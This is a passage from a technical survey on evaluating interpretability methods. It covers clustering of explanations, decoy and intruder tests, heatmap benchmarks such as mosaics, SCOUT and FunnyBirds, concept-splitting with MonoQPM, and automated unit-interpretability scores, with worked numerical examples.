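*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies variants of the method to find thousands of clusters, then traces which internal features cause the predictions in each. The paper calls evaluating the results an "important open problem", and two of its examples show why. In one cluster, which appeared to be about continuing sequences, some features handled sequences in general and others recognised a specific pattern, such as "A3", earlier in the text. In another, the model predicted "to" through two separate mechanisms. Both clusters would score perfectly against labels that describe the output, but each would count as a mixture if the labels described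 the mechanism.

### Newer checks without labels

Later work has mostly evaluated such clusters without known groups. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sample 500 answers to one question from the language model Qwen3-8B and cluster them by meaning and attribution together. The attributions measure how much internal features active on the question contributed to each answer's words.

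In 94% of comparisons, their clusters had a lower combined error (distance from the cluster centres) than clusters based on meaning or attribution alone. This is weak evidence, because their method minimises both parts of that error and each baseline minimises only one. Their silhouette scores are more informative. The same clusters could score well when distance was measured by meaning and poorly when it was measured by attribution, or the reverse, so a silhouette score is of little use unless it is based on the right distance.

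Cho and colleagues also intervened in the model. They strengthened or weakened the features that mattered most for a typical answer in a cluster, and checked whether the model's preference for that cluster's answers changed in the same direction. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was 0.20 to 0.35, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. The features therefore influence the answers, but this doesn't show that the cluster boundaries are in the right places.

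*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) breaks down the gradients of 5,000 training examples into 500 shared directions. The coherence of a direction is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its top 20 examples. Only five directions scored above 0.5, including ones for arithmetic and grammar correction. But coherence poorly predicted how much a direction could change the model's behaviour. Moving the weights along a direction with a coherence of 0.10 raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. A direction for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.65, but moving the weights along it raised the share of those answers from 39% to 51% at best.

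### Telling clusters from decoys

A decoy test checks whether a judge can recognise what the members of a cluster have in common without anyone specifying it in advance. The judge sees one set of examples from a single cluster and another drawn from many clusters, and has to say which is the real cluster, so random guessing is right half the time.

One such test clustered activations from a layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The algorithm produced 64 clusters and then split them repeatedly until there were 2,048. Another language model then had to tell a real set, the 20 text snippets nearest a cluster's centre, from a decoy set with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Over 500 trials, it picked the real set about 97% of the time, and accuracy was already nearly that high with 64 clusters.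 For the features of a sparse autoencoder, it was right only about 79% of the time.

The comparison with the autoencoder is unfair. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 snippets were the best of about 161,000 candidates. The autoencoder had only about 39 candidates per feature, so its 20 snippets included many weak examples. The 97% also applies only to the centres of clusters, since the judge never saw the other 99.99% of their members, which purity and the ARI do count.

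Decoy tests are also easy to pass because any neighbourhood in an activation space can have a theme, as the BERT illusion showed, so even an arbitrary cluster of neighbouring activations could pass. For example, when k-means split a cluster of verbs in the Qwen model, "is", "was", "are" and "be" ended up on both sides. Either half could beat decoys drawn from the whole activation space, although the split seems meaningless. Drawing the decoys from the other half would be a much harder test.

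Known labels can expose a bad boundary or missing members, but only for the grouping they describe. Several of the Qwen clusters contained the word "in", one at the start of sentences, one after verbs and one in medical text. Scoring against labels based on the word would penalise this split, while a decoy test could show that each cluster has its own theme. A decoy test is therefore better for unexpected groups, and labels are better for checking whether a method recovers a known group. Neither shows that the model uses the group, which requires an intervention such as Cho and colleagues' steering.

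### Choices that move the score

The choice of similarity measure alone can determine how well clusters match known groups, and the best measure can differ between benchmarks. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* clusters the components of 20 small networks with known mechanisms, rather than explanations of inputs. Grouping components that matter for the same inputs gave an average ARI of 0.99, while grouping them by Fisher cosine, a gradient-based comparison of their effects on the output, gave −0.01. On a second benchmark, with 27 planted groupings, Fisher cosine did better, scoring 0.36 against about 0 for the other measure.

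The clustering step can also lose information that the similarities contain. Another of Mayner's measures had an AUC of 0.94 for distinguishing pairs with the same mechanism from other pairs, but the clusters built from it had an ARI of only 0.25. Both figures are worth reporting for explanations too. If the AUC is high and the ARI is low, the explanations separate the hidden groups, and the low ARI is probably due to the clustering algorithm.

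These ARIs assume the correct number of clusters, which nobody knows in a real investigation. When Mayner averaged over a range of numbers, the best measure's lead over Fisher cosine fell from 1.00 to 0.48. DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters, but it does need a maximum distance between neighbouring points. Suppose six heatmaps lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, the first three come from one subclass and the last three from another, and two neighbouring points are enough to start a cluster. A distance of 1 gives the two correct clusters and an ARI of 1. A distance of 3 joins everything into one cluster, and a distance of 0.5 marks everything as noise. Kage and Andreadis report both failures when they didn't tune the distance carefully.

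If a benchmark leaves noise points out of the score, an algorithm can cluster the ten easiest heatmaps out of 100, label the rest as noise and get an ARI of 1. Counting each noise point as a cluster of one prevents this.

Whoever tunes these settings must not use the hidden labels that will later score the result. With digits, one could choose the distance using the ten pairs among 0 to 4, then test it unchanged on the ten pairs among 5 to 9. If there are no separate groups for tuning, reporting the whole curve of scores across different settings is more honest than reporting only its highest point.

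Labels may also be coarser or finer than the clusters. In the table above, the four pairs never mix subclasses, but their ARI is only 0.36 because they split each subclass in two. Reverse purity helps to diagnose this. It is the largest share of a subclass's members found in any one cluster, which is 0.5 for the four pairs. High purity with low reverse purity means that the clusters are too fine for the labels, rather than wrong. Rosser's directions would show this pattern, since grammar correction appears in three of the 50 most coherent directions and code generation in five.

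Changing the level of detail can't help if the labels describe a different property. For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Cho and colleagues' method returned three, five or nine clusters depending on one setting. The three coarse clusters grouped answers by style, such as whether the song title was in bold, and the singers named varied widely within each. These clusters would score low against labels based on the singer, even if the clusters correctly describe how the model produced its answers. Bird photographs, by contrast, have nested labels, so a benchmark can score the same clusters against species, genus and family and report all three scores.

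## Testing heatmaps on similar and dissimilar classes

Similarity labels for individual parts make it possible to check whether a heatmap points to the right place, because only parts that differ between two classes can be used to distinguish them. Matrices and clusters don't allow this check because they only compare explanations with one another.

Bernese mountain dogs and Greater Swiss mountain dogs have the same black, white and rust colouring, but only the Bernese has long fur. Suppose the colours add 3 to a network's score for either breed, while long fur adds 1 to the Bernese score and subtracts 1 from the Greater Swiss score. A faithful heatmap of the Bernese score gives most of its attribution to the colours. To explain why the network chose Bernese rather than Greater Swiss, we subtract the Greater Swiss score from the Bernese score, which leaves 0 for the colours and 1 − (−1) =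 2 for the fur. We can therefore use similarity labels to predict where a heatmap should point when it contrasts two classes, but not always when it explains one class alone.

### Shared and discriminating parts

*Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) used part labels to test a method that highlights the regions that leave a network uncertain between two classes. A region is correct if the two classes share its attributes. The highlighted regions tended to contain shared attributes, and Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that networks deliberate somewhat as people do. This suggestion goes beyond the evidence, because the same region can be ambiguous to a network and to a person for different reasons.

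Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, reversed the test. SCOUT explains why an image belongs to class A rather than class B, so it should highlight the parts that differ. They derived the ground truth from the bird attributes in CUB-2011 and the dataset's labels for the positions of 15 body parts:

1. For each species and part, estimate the probability of each attribute, such as a white or a black throat.
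2. Compare the two species' probabilities for the part. For each attribute, multiply the difference between the probabilities by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Add up the results and take the exponential. Identical parts get 1, and there is no upper limit.
3. Rank every combination of two species and a part by this number. The top 80% count as discriminating.
4. Keep only the region where the heatmap exceeds a threshold, and check which parts have their labelled point inside it.

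Suppose 90% of one albatross species have white throats and 10% have black, while in the other species 10% have white and 90% have black. The sum is 0.8 × ln 9 + 0.8 × ln 9 = 3.5, and its exponential is about 34. If the legs are dark in 60% of one species and 50% of the other, the exponential is only 1.04. An attribute that one species never has would make the ratio infinite or zero, so anyone using this formula has to replace frequencies of zero with a small number.

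Precision is the share of parts inside the region that are discriminating, and recall is the share of discriminating parts that the region contains. If the throat, beak, crown and forehead differ and the region contains the throat, beak and tail, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. For datasets with outlined parts, the score is instead the overlap between the region and the outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. Wang and Vasconcelos used this score for photographs of scenes, where an object counts as discriminating if it occurs in only one of the two kinds of scene.

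### What SCOUT scored

SCOUT multiplies three values at each location: the attribution for class A, the maximum attribution for class B minus B's attribution at that location, and the attribution for the network's confidence. If a location has attributions of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.9 for confidence, and B's maximum is 1, the result is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 ≈ 0.58. If B's attribution were 0.9 instead, the result would be about 0.07.

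The table compares SCOUT with an earlier method that searches exhaustively for image features to swap between the classes. Wang and Vasconcelos chose class B at random to simulate beginners and used a smaller network's prediction, usually a similar species, to simulate advanced users.

| Network and user | Precision: search | Precision: SCOUT | Recall: search | Recall: SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
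| VGG16, beginner | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| VGG16, advanced | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, advanced | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Recall is low because the search is too slow for large regions, so both methods could highlight only about 0.5% of the image with VGG16 and 2% with ResNet-50. Since 80% of all combinations count as discriminating, a region that covered parts at random would have a precision of about 0.8 for random pairs of species. For beginners, SCOUT's precision is barely above that level, and the search's is below it. Fewer parts differ between similar species, so the chance level must be lower for them, but Wang and Vasconcelos don't report it.

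Their experiment with people is stronger evidence that SCOUT finds real differences. Students who couldn't tell two warblers apart saw ten pairs of photographs with only the highlighted regions lit. They then classified new photographs with 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for students who saw the whole images and 60% for those who saw random regions. This shows the regions are useful for teaching, though the network may have relied on something else. In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), Wang and Vasconcelos combine both kinds of explanation, so users can see what made a prediction uncertain and why the network rejected an alternative.

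### Expert masks for look-alike birds

Attributes and part positions don't always capture what separates very similar species. For *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) therefore commissioned outlines of the features that experts use. They chose two waxwings and three sparrows that people often confuse, and took two to four features per species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's identification guide. An annotator outlined these features wherever they were visible in 300 photographs for $125, or about 42 cents per photograph. At that rate, outlining all 11,788 photographs in CUB-2011 would cost about $4,900, not counting the time needed to write instructions and check the work.

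The proposed method, DCNE, starts from 300 heatmaps per image, each showing the relevance that flows through one neuron, and compresses them into ten. The score for each expert feature is its overlap with the best-matching heatmap. The full set of 300 had the highest average score, DCNE came second, and the ten most relevant neurons did much worse than DCNE.

Taking the best match favours larger sets, as it did in the Domino tests, so the fair comparison is between the two sets of ten. DCNE did clearly better in that comparison.

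The score also penalises explanations that divide the bird differently from the experts. The Bohemian waxwing has two white wing stripes, which the experts treat as one feature but DCNE put in separate heatmaps. If each stripe covers 50 pixels and each heatmap matches one stripe perfectly, the best overlap is 50/100 = 0.5, although the two heatmaps together cover every pixel. DCNE also merged the white-crowned sparrow's orange beak and striped crown, which the experts treat as separate features.

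No method located the cedar waxwing's white undertail well. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network doesn't detect it, which is plausible, but they could have tested this by covering the undertail and measuring the change in the network's score. They also found a group of cedar waxwing heatmaps that seemed to match the thin branches these birds perch on. A network could well use branches to recognise the species, and a heatmap that faithfully showed this would score 0 against every outline on the bird.

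### Mosaics and the Focus score

Mosaic tests need no part labels. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute a heatmap of the network's score for the target class. The Focus score is the share of the mosaic's positive attribution that falls on the two target tiles.

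Suppose the target is "cat", and the positive attribution is 5 on one cat, 3 on the other, 1 on a car and 1 on a boat. Focus is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Random attribution would score 0.5 on average, because the cats take up half the area. If only one of the four images were a cat, random attribution would average 0.25.

Grad-CAM had an average score of 0.94 over 2,812 mosaics when the network was trained to separate cats from dogs. The average fell to 0.49 when the network had random weights, so the score depends on what the network learned. The table gives averages for another network, ResNet-18. LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

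| Method | Cats and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The network affects these scores too. Grad-CAM averaged 0.88 on ImageNet with ResNet-18 (61% accuracy) but 0.79 with AlexNet (36% accuracy). A comparison of explanation methods therefore has to use the same network throughout.

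Integrated gradients, which gave near-random results on photographs, did better on text. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and Cafagna joined sentences from different classes instead of photographs, and integrated gradients was the best of six methods overall.

### Why similar classes make mosaics hard to interpret

Focus assumes that the evidence for a class is mostly in pictures of that class. This is reasonable for cats and cars, but not for the two mountain dogs. If a network recognises a Bernese by its colours alone, all four tiles contain the same evidence. A faithful heatmap then scores about 0.5, the same as a random one.

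The assumption can also fail for zoologically unrelated classes. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for pairs of classes with low Focus scores and found peacocks and iguanas. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM highlighted the peacocks and scored 0.82. In another, it scored 0.49 because it also highlighted a round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. They interpret this as a bias in the network. But a low score could also come from a bad heatmap, so Focus can't be used to evaluate the network and the explanation method at once. They chose Grad-CAM because it had scored well on Focus, which makes a real bias more likely but doesn't prove it in any one image.

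Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested how much the choice of classes affects the results. They made 200 mosaics of cats and sports cars and 200 of the two mountain dogs, and compared eight explanation methods on them. Focus was much lower for the dogs. The ranking of the methods also varied more from one mosaic to the next, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every mosaic and about 0 if the orders are random.

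| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

A researcher who tested only on the dogs would therefore learn little about which method is best. It is also unclear how much ResNet-50 confuses the two breeds. Its top five predictions include both breeds for nearly every dog mosaic, but this doesn't indicate confusion because both are in the picture. Measuring its accuracy on single photographs of each breed would show how much it confuses them.

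### Adding negative attribution

Focus ignores negative attribution, which marks evidence against the target class. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, began to include it, and Fresz and colleagues extended the set of scores. Positive attribution is correct on target tiles, and negative attribution is correct on the others. Suppose the cats in the earlier example also have 1 unit of negative attribution, and the car and boat have 3:

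- Precision, which is the Focus score, is still 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80.
- Sensitivity is the positive share of the attribution on the target tiles, 8/(8 + 1) = 0.89.
- Specificity is the negative share of the attribution on the other tiles, 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

B-cos networks, which are designed to produce heatmaps directly, had high precision but a specificity near 0 because they give almost no negative attribution. This weakness had not shown up in Focus scores. On ImageNet mosaics, no method's average specificity with ResNet-50 reached 0.6.

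Fresz and colleagues consider the added scores more reliable than precision because these scores rank the methods more consistently. On the dogs, for the four methods that give negative attribution, alpha was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision. However, a method with no negative values gets a sensitivity of 1 wherever it places positive attribution. The high consistency may mostly reflect how much negative attribution each method produces, which varies little between images. Fresz and colleagues note that a reliable score isn't necessarily valid, and that a method could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel on a target tile.

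### Ranking images instead of methods

In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) fill all four tiles of each mosaic with images of the same class. They first cluster the images of a class by their activations, then build mosaics from two clusters at a time. A cluster's dominance is its share of the Grad-CAM attribution, averaged over 25 mosaics. If front views of babies get 0.7 and side views get 0.3, front views dominate, and if both get 0.5, neither does.

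In CIFAR-100, front views of babies dominated side views, and colourful trains seen from the side dominated dark ones seen from the front. The clusters with the lowest dominance tended to have few similar images in the training data, so dominance could help to find kinds of image that the training data lack. This pattern did not hold for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, where one cluster had only three images. Dominance can't test Grad-CAM, because there is no correct answer when every tile shows a baby.

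### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid uncertainty about what the classes share by designing the classes. Their computer-generated birds have a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, each in three to nine versions. These give 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as species. The similarity of two species can then be measured exactly, as the number of parts they have in common. The training data include incomplete birds, as in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' benchmark.

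The target sensitivity test checks whether the explanation changes correctly with the class. It compares each bird with two other species. One shares exactly two parts with the bird, such as the beak and wings, and the other shares two different parts, such as the feet and tail. The heatmap for the first species should give more attribution to the beak and wings, and less to the feet and tail, than the heatmap for the second. Each correct comparison earns half a point.

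| Attribution | Beak and wings | Feet and tail |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for the first species | 5 | 2 |
| Heatmap for the second species | 3 | 1 |

Here the first comparison is correct because 5 is more than 3, but the second is wrong because 2 is not less than 1, so the score is 0.5. Random attribution also averages 0.5, and a method that returns the same heatmap for both species scores 0.

Hesse and colleagues include a bird only if the network uses the parts as expected. Removing the beak and wings must lower the first species' score more than removing the feet and tail does, and for the second species, removing the feet and tail must lower the score more. This filter is the test's main advantage over Focus, because it excludes birds for which the network confuses the two species.

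| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, signs removed | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, the scores they checked changed by up to 0.07, so small differences in the table mean little. Grad-CAM's score drops by much more, from 0.93 on one type of network to chance level on another, which shows that a method can work on one type and fail on another.

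Integrated gradients scored very well here but close to chance on Focus. One likely reason is that the two benchmarks treat negative values differently. Suppose the target tiles have 51 units of positive and 49 of negative attribution, and the other tiles have the reverse. Focus counts only the positive values and gives 51/100 = 0.51. Adding the values with their signs gives 2 and −2, which correctly separates the tiles. FunnyBirds uses signed sums, and removing the signs lowered the scores. The scores were still well above chance, so the simpler images or different networks probably matter too.

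A heatmap can pass this test and still rank the parts incorrectly. In another test, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the drops in the class score with the attributions. The average rank correlation was only 0.18 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, and the best result was 0.58, for RISE on the vision transformer.

### What a failure means

| Test | Images | Labels needed | Possible causes of a low score |
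|---|---|---|---|
| Part labels and expert masks | Ordinary photographs | Positions and attributes of parts, or outlines | Explanation method, network or labels |
| Mosaics | Photographs in a grid | Classes only | Explanation method or network |
| FunnyBirds target sensitivity | Computer-generated birds | None after the design | Mainly the explanation method |

Mosaics are easy to make, but they are less realistic than the ordinary photographs they contain. ResNet-50's top prediction was neither "tabby" nor "sports car" on more than half of the cat and car mosaics. Some of these errors may be near misses, such as another kind of cat, and one of the two labels was among the top five predictions much more often than it was the top prediction. Still, the network learned from single pictures and may behave differently on a grid.

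FunnyBirds is the best of these tests for rejecting a method, because the filter removes the most obvious alternative explanation for a failure. Success is weaker evidence that a method works on photographs, as with hand-built networks. Part labels allow tests on the images people care about, but a low score shows only that the heatmap does not match the experts' judgment.

When a heatmap highlights a tile from the wrong class, one can test why. In the peacock mosaic, one could replace the iguana with a picture of a teapot and recompute the peacock score. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the iguana contributed to it and the highlight was correct. If the score stays at 0.6, the heatmap was probably wrong. Hiding the iguana's round patch would then show whether the patch was responsible.

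Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Sukrut Rao and colleagues, who gave each tile its own output layer so that a class score can depend on only one tile. Any attribution on another tile is then an error, even if both tiles show mountain dogs. This removes the ambiguity but changes the network, so the test can't show whether the original network confuses the two breeds.

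## Testing learned concepts and internal features

A heatmap explains one output for one input. A claim about an internal feature, such as "this feature detects red eyes", covers every input that activates the feature, so it needs a different test. Researchers can check whether the inputs that activate the feature, or their classes, belong together. With language models, they can also change the feature and see whether only the labelled concept changes in the output.

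### How MonoQPM splits a feature

In QPM, the classifier that represents each class by five features, a feature may be assigned to both seabirds and sparrows. A photograph of a gull then raises the scores of the sparrows too. MonoQPM, which Norrenbrock and colleagues derive from a trained QPM, splits such features into separate concepts without retraining the network. It treats each feature in turn:

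1. Take the training images of all the classes assigned to the feature, and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each channel (a grid of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places), record the fraction of positions that are active. A channel with activations of 0, 2, 0 and 5 gets 0.5. The last layers are left out because their activations mostly reflect the final decision.
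3. Reduce each image's list of fractions to one number. Principal component analysis first shortens the list, and linear discriminant analysis then finds the single direction that best separates the assigned classes, relative to the spread within each class.
4. Fit one, two, three or more bell curves to these numbers, and treat each curve as a concept. The best number of curves, m, is the one with the lowest value of (3m − 1) × ln n − 2 × ln L, where n is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the curves. With 1,000 images, each extra curve adds 3 × 6.9 = 20.7 to the first term, so it has to raise ln L by more than 10.3 to be worth including.
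5. Assign each class to every concept to which its images belong with an average probability of at least half an equal share. With two concepts, the threshold is 0.25.

One bird feature split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. The Parakeet Auklet's images had average probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34 for the two concepts, so it belongs to both. When MonoQPM classifies an image, it activates only the concept containing the feature's highest-scoring class. An image of a gull therefore no longer raises the scores of classes that belong only to the sparrow concept.

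Norrenbrock and colleagues report that splitting a feature typically improves the criterion in step 4 by about ten times the amount that statisticians consider very strong evidence. This shows that one bell curve fits badly, but a single lopsided cluster can also need two curves. Step 3 also chooses the direction that separates the classes, which makes separate clusters more likely. It's also unclear from the images whether one feature that MonoQPM split responds to the eyes of all its birds or to something different in each group.

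### Concept Classes Similarity and CUBCars

To check the concepts against labels, Norrenbrock and colleagues use a score called Concept Classes Similarity:

(1 / number of concepts) × sum over concepts of (average labelled similarity of all pairs of classes in the concept)

CUBCars combines the CUB-2011 birds with another public dataset, Stanford Cars. A pair of classes scores 1 if both come from the same dataset and 0 otherwise. Suppose one concept contains three bird classes and one car class, and another contains two car classes. Three of the first concept's six pairs match, so it scores 0.5. The second concept scores 1. The overall score is the mean of the two, 0.75, so small concepts count as much as large ones. Averaging over all seven pairs instead would give 4/7 = 0.57.

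The 200 bird and 196 car classes form 78,210 pairs, of which 19,900 are two birds and 19,110 are two cars. Random pairs would therefore score 39,010/78,210 = 0.50.

| Version (ResNet-50) | Concepts per feature | CUBCars | Birds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPM, unsplit | 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Baseline, one split | 2 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Baseline, two splits | 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| MonoQPM | 2.64 (CUBCars), 2.58 (birds) | 1.00 | 0.70 |

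The unsplit features score about 0.62 on CUBCars, only slightly above the chance level of 0.50, so many of them respond to both birds and cars. The unsplit score is a better reference point than chance for judging a splitting method. Dividing a feature's classes at random would leave the score at about 0.62, because the expected similarity within each part is the same as in the whole feature.

The baseline groups classes whose weights were similar in the ordinary network from which QPM was made. It makes a fixed number of splits, placing them where they most reduce the variation within groups, so it may split one feature several times and leave a mixed feature undivided. This could explain why it scores below 1.00. MonoQPM also scored 1.00 with ResNet-34 and Inception-v3, while the baseline scored between 0.80 and 0.91.

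MonoQPM never receives a label for whether an image comes from the bird or the car dataset, so its perfect score is a real success. But it does use the class labels, and birds and cars differ in so many ways that they are easy to tell apart.

### Reading the score with the number of concepts

On the birds alone, the cruder method scores 0.73 to MonoQPM's 0.70, but it uses three concepts per feature, compared with 2.58 for MonoQPM. With two concepts per feature, the cruder method still matches MonoQPM, so MonoQPM has no advantage on the birds by this score.

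Its advantage is in prediction. Norrenbrock and colleagues evaluate this with the prediction loss, which the baseline makes worse, and with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency. Smaller sets are more useful. Fuzziness measures how easily wrong classes get into the sets, and it depends on the rule for building them. The threshold rule includes every class whose probability is high enough. The adaptive rule adds up the probabilities of the most likely classes, so it is sensitive to small scores for unlikely ones.

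| Version (birds) | Fuzziness, threshold rule | Fuzziness, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| QPM, unsplit | 1.18 | 2.75 |
| Baseline, one split | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Baseline, two splits | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| MonoQPM | 1.03 | 1.97 |

With two splits, the baseline has the highest label score but does worse than the unsplit model under the threshold rule. MonoQPM improves on the unsplit model under both rules. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets under the adaptive rule are 66% as large as QPM's when both must contain the right class 88% of the time.

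Smaller sets are useful in themselves, but they don't prove that the original feature mixed unrelated concepts. MonoQPM uses the highest-scoring class to decide which concept is active, so it suppresses classes unlike that one. Splitting one broad concept into groups of similar classes could also shrink the sets.

The number of concepts is uncertain too. Replacing the criterion in step 4 with other standard ones gave between 2.47 and 3.37 concepts per bird feature, with almost the same fuzziness. These results don't show which number is right.

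Concepts with only one class, which Norrenbrock and colleagues found in an aircraft dataset, need a separate rule because the formula would divide by zero. In the earlier example of two gulls and a hummingbird, leaving out the hummingbird's separate concept gives a score of 0.9, counting it as 0 gives 0.45, and counting it as 1 gives 0.95. Leaving such concepts out or counting them as 1 rewards splitting off single classes. It seems best to leave them out but report how many there are.

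The opposite problem occurs when two concepts contain the same classes. MonoQPM found three concepts in one CUBCars feature, but two of them covered exactly the same cars. The score counts both, although for prediction the feature has only been split once.

### Birds represented by cars

The idea of using birds and cars as classes with nothing in common comes from Baniecki and Biecek's *Birds look like cars* (2025). They studied ProtoViT, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored prototypes. Each prototype is the network's representation of part of a training image. ProtoViT explains a prediction by showing the matching parts side by side, so a user can see, for example, that two wings look alike.

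Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on the 200 bird species in CUB-2011, then replaced every prototype with the part of a car photograph most similar to it by the network's own measure. After fine-tuning, the network still recognised most of the birds. They also tried prototypes from 13 bird species that are not in CUB-2011.

| Network underneath | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
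|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the most important match for a Least Auklet was between its eye and a car's headlight. The similarity was 3.23 out of 4, which is the sum of four cosines averaging 0.81. Other prototypes matched black wings with black car doors, and blue feathers with blue paintwork.

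A bird's similarities to 2,000 car parts can contain enough information for the last layer to identify the bird, just as we can locate a house by its distances from a few landmarks, even if none of them is a house. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes mean anything to a person.

A model's own similarity score therefore can't serve as evidence that two things are alike in a way people would recognise. A cosine similarity of 0.81 doesn't show which property of the images produced it, so people supply a reason themselves. Someone who sees only a round eye next to a round headlight may find the match convincing, which Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias. Labels from outside the model would immediately show that none of the car prototypes comes from a similar bird.

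Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are uninterpretable. But their attack replaced the prototypes deliberately, so it shows only that the design doesn't guarantee meaningful prototypes. Ordinary training may still produce some. Baniecki and Biecek also note that the attack doesn't work on PIP-Net, which doesn't copy its prototypes from images, or on networks trained to predict labelled concepts.

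CUBCars could wrongly count one concept as two. For example, a network might have a single concept for "small, round and shiny" that applies to both eyes and headlights. Norrenbrock and colleagues make an exception only for colour. A first test would be to cover the eyes and headlights and check whether the feature switches off for both, though it could still be detecting them separately.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

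Class labels are too coarse for a feature that responds to something like stripes on any object. An alternative is to compare the inputs themselves. In an established experiment, people see images that activate a unit (a neuron or channel) strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and choose the one that activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

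In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replace the people with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For each new image, they subtract its average similarity to the weak examples from its average similarity to the strong ones. They then subtract the weak image's result from the strong image's, rescale the difference and convert it into a probability of choosing correctly. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

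Suppose a unit responds only to cats. The new cat picture has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.5. The other picture has 0.2 for both, a difference of 0. The rescaling constant is 0.16, and the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5/0.16)) = 0.96

The paper's formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. Multiplying would cap the probability at 0.66, but the paper reports scores of 0.99.

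The machine scores agree very well with human results. An earlier study had tested 767 units from nine models, with about 30 people per unit, and the correlation between the machine and human scores was 0.80. This is close to the limit of 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimate from the noise in the human data. They also used the machine scores to predict human results in advance. From each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them on 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units, less well on randomly chosen units and worst on the low-scoring units, and the correlation was 0.85.

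This check largely removes the usual objection to using another network as the judge, at least for the kinds of unit tested so far. It also makes much larger studies possible. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

But a high score doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one concept. Suppose the unit responds equally to cats and cars, and half the strong examples show each. The new cat picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the cats and 0.2 to the cars, or 0.45 on average. The difference from the weak examples falls to 0.25, but the probability is still 0.83. The score also uses only the images with the most extreme activations, so it leaves out most of what the unit responds to.

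### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, designed a similar test for the features of sparse autoencoders in language models. The usual method is to have a language model describe a feature in words and then score the description. A low score can mean either that the feature is unclear or that the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose leave out the description and show a judge five short pieces of text. Four of them activate the feature, and the judge has to find the intruder, which doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

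The test marks the words that activate the feature in the four real examples and a similar number of random words in the intruder, so the marks alone don't reveal the intruder. The real examples all come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the feature's activation strengths, so the score covers weak activations as well as the strongest, unlike lists of a neuron's top ten sentences.

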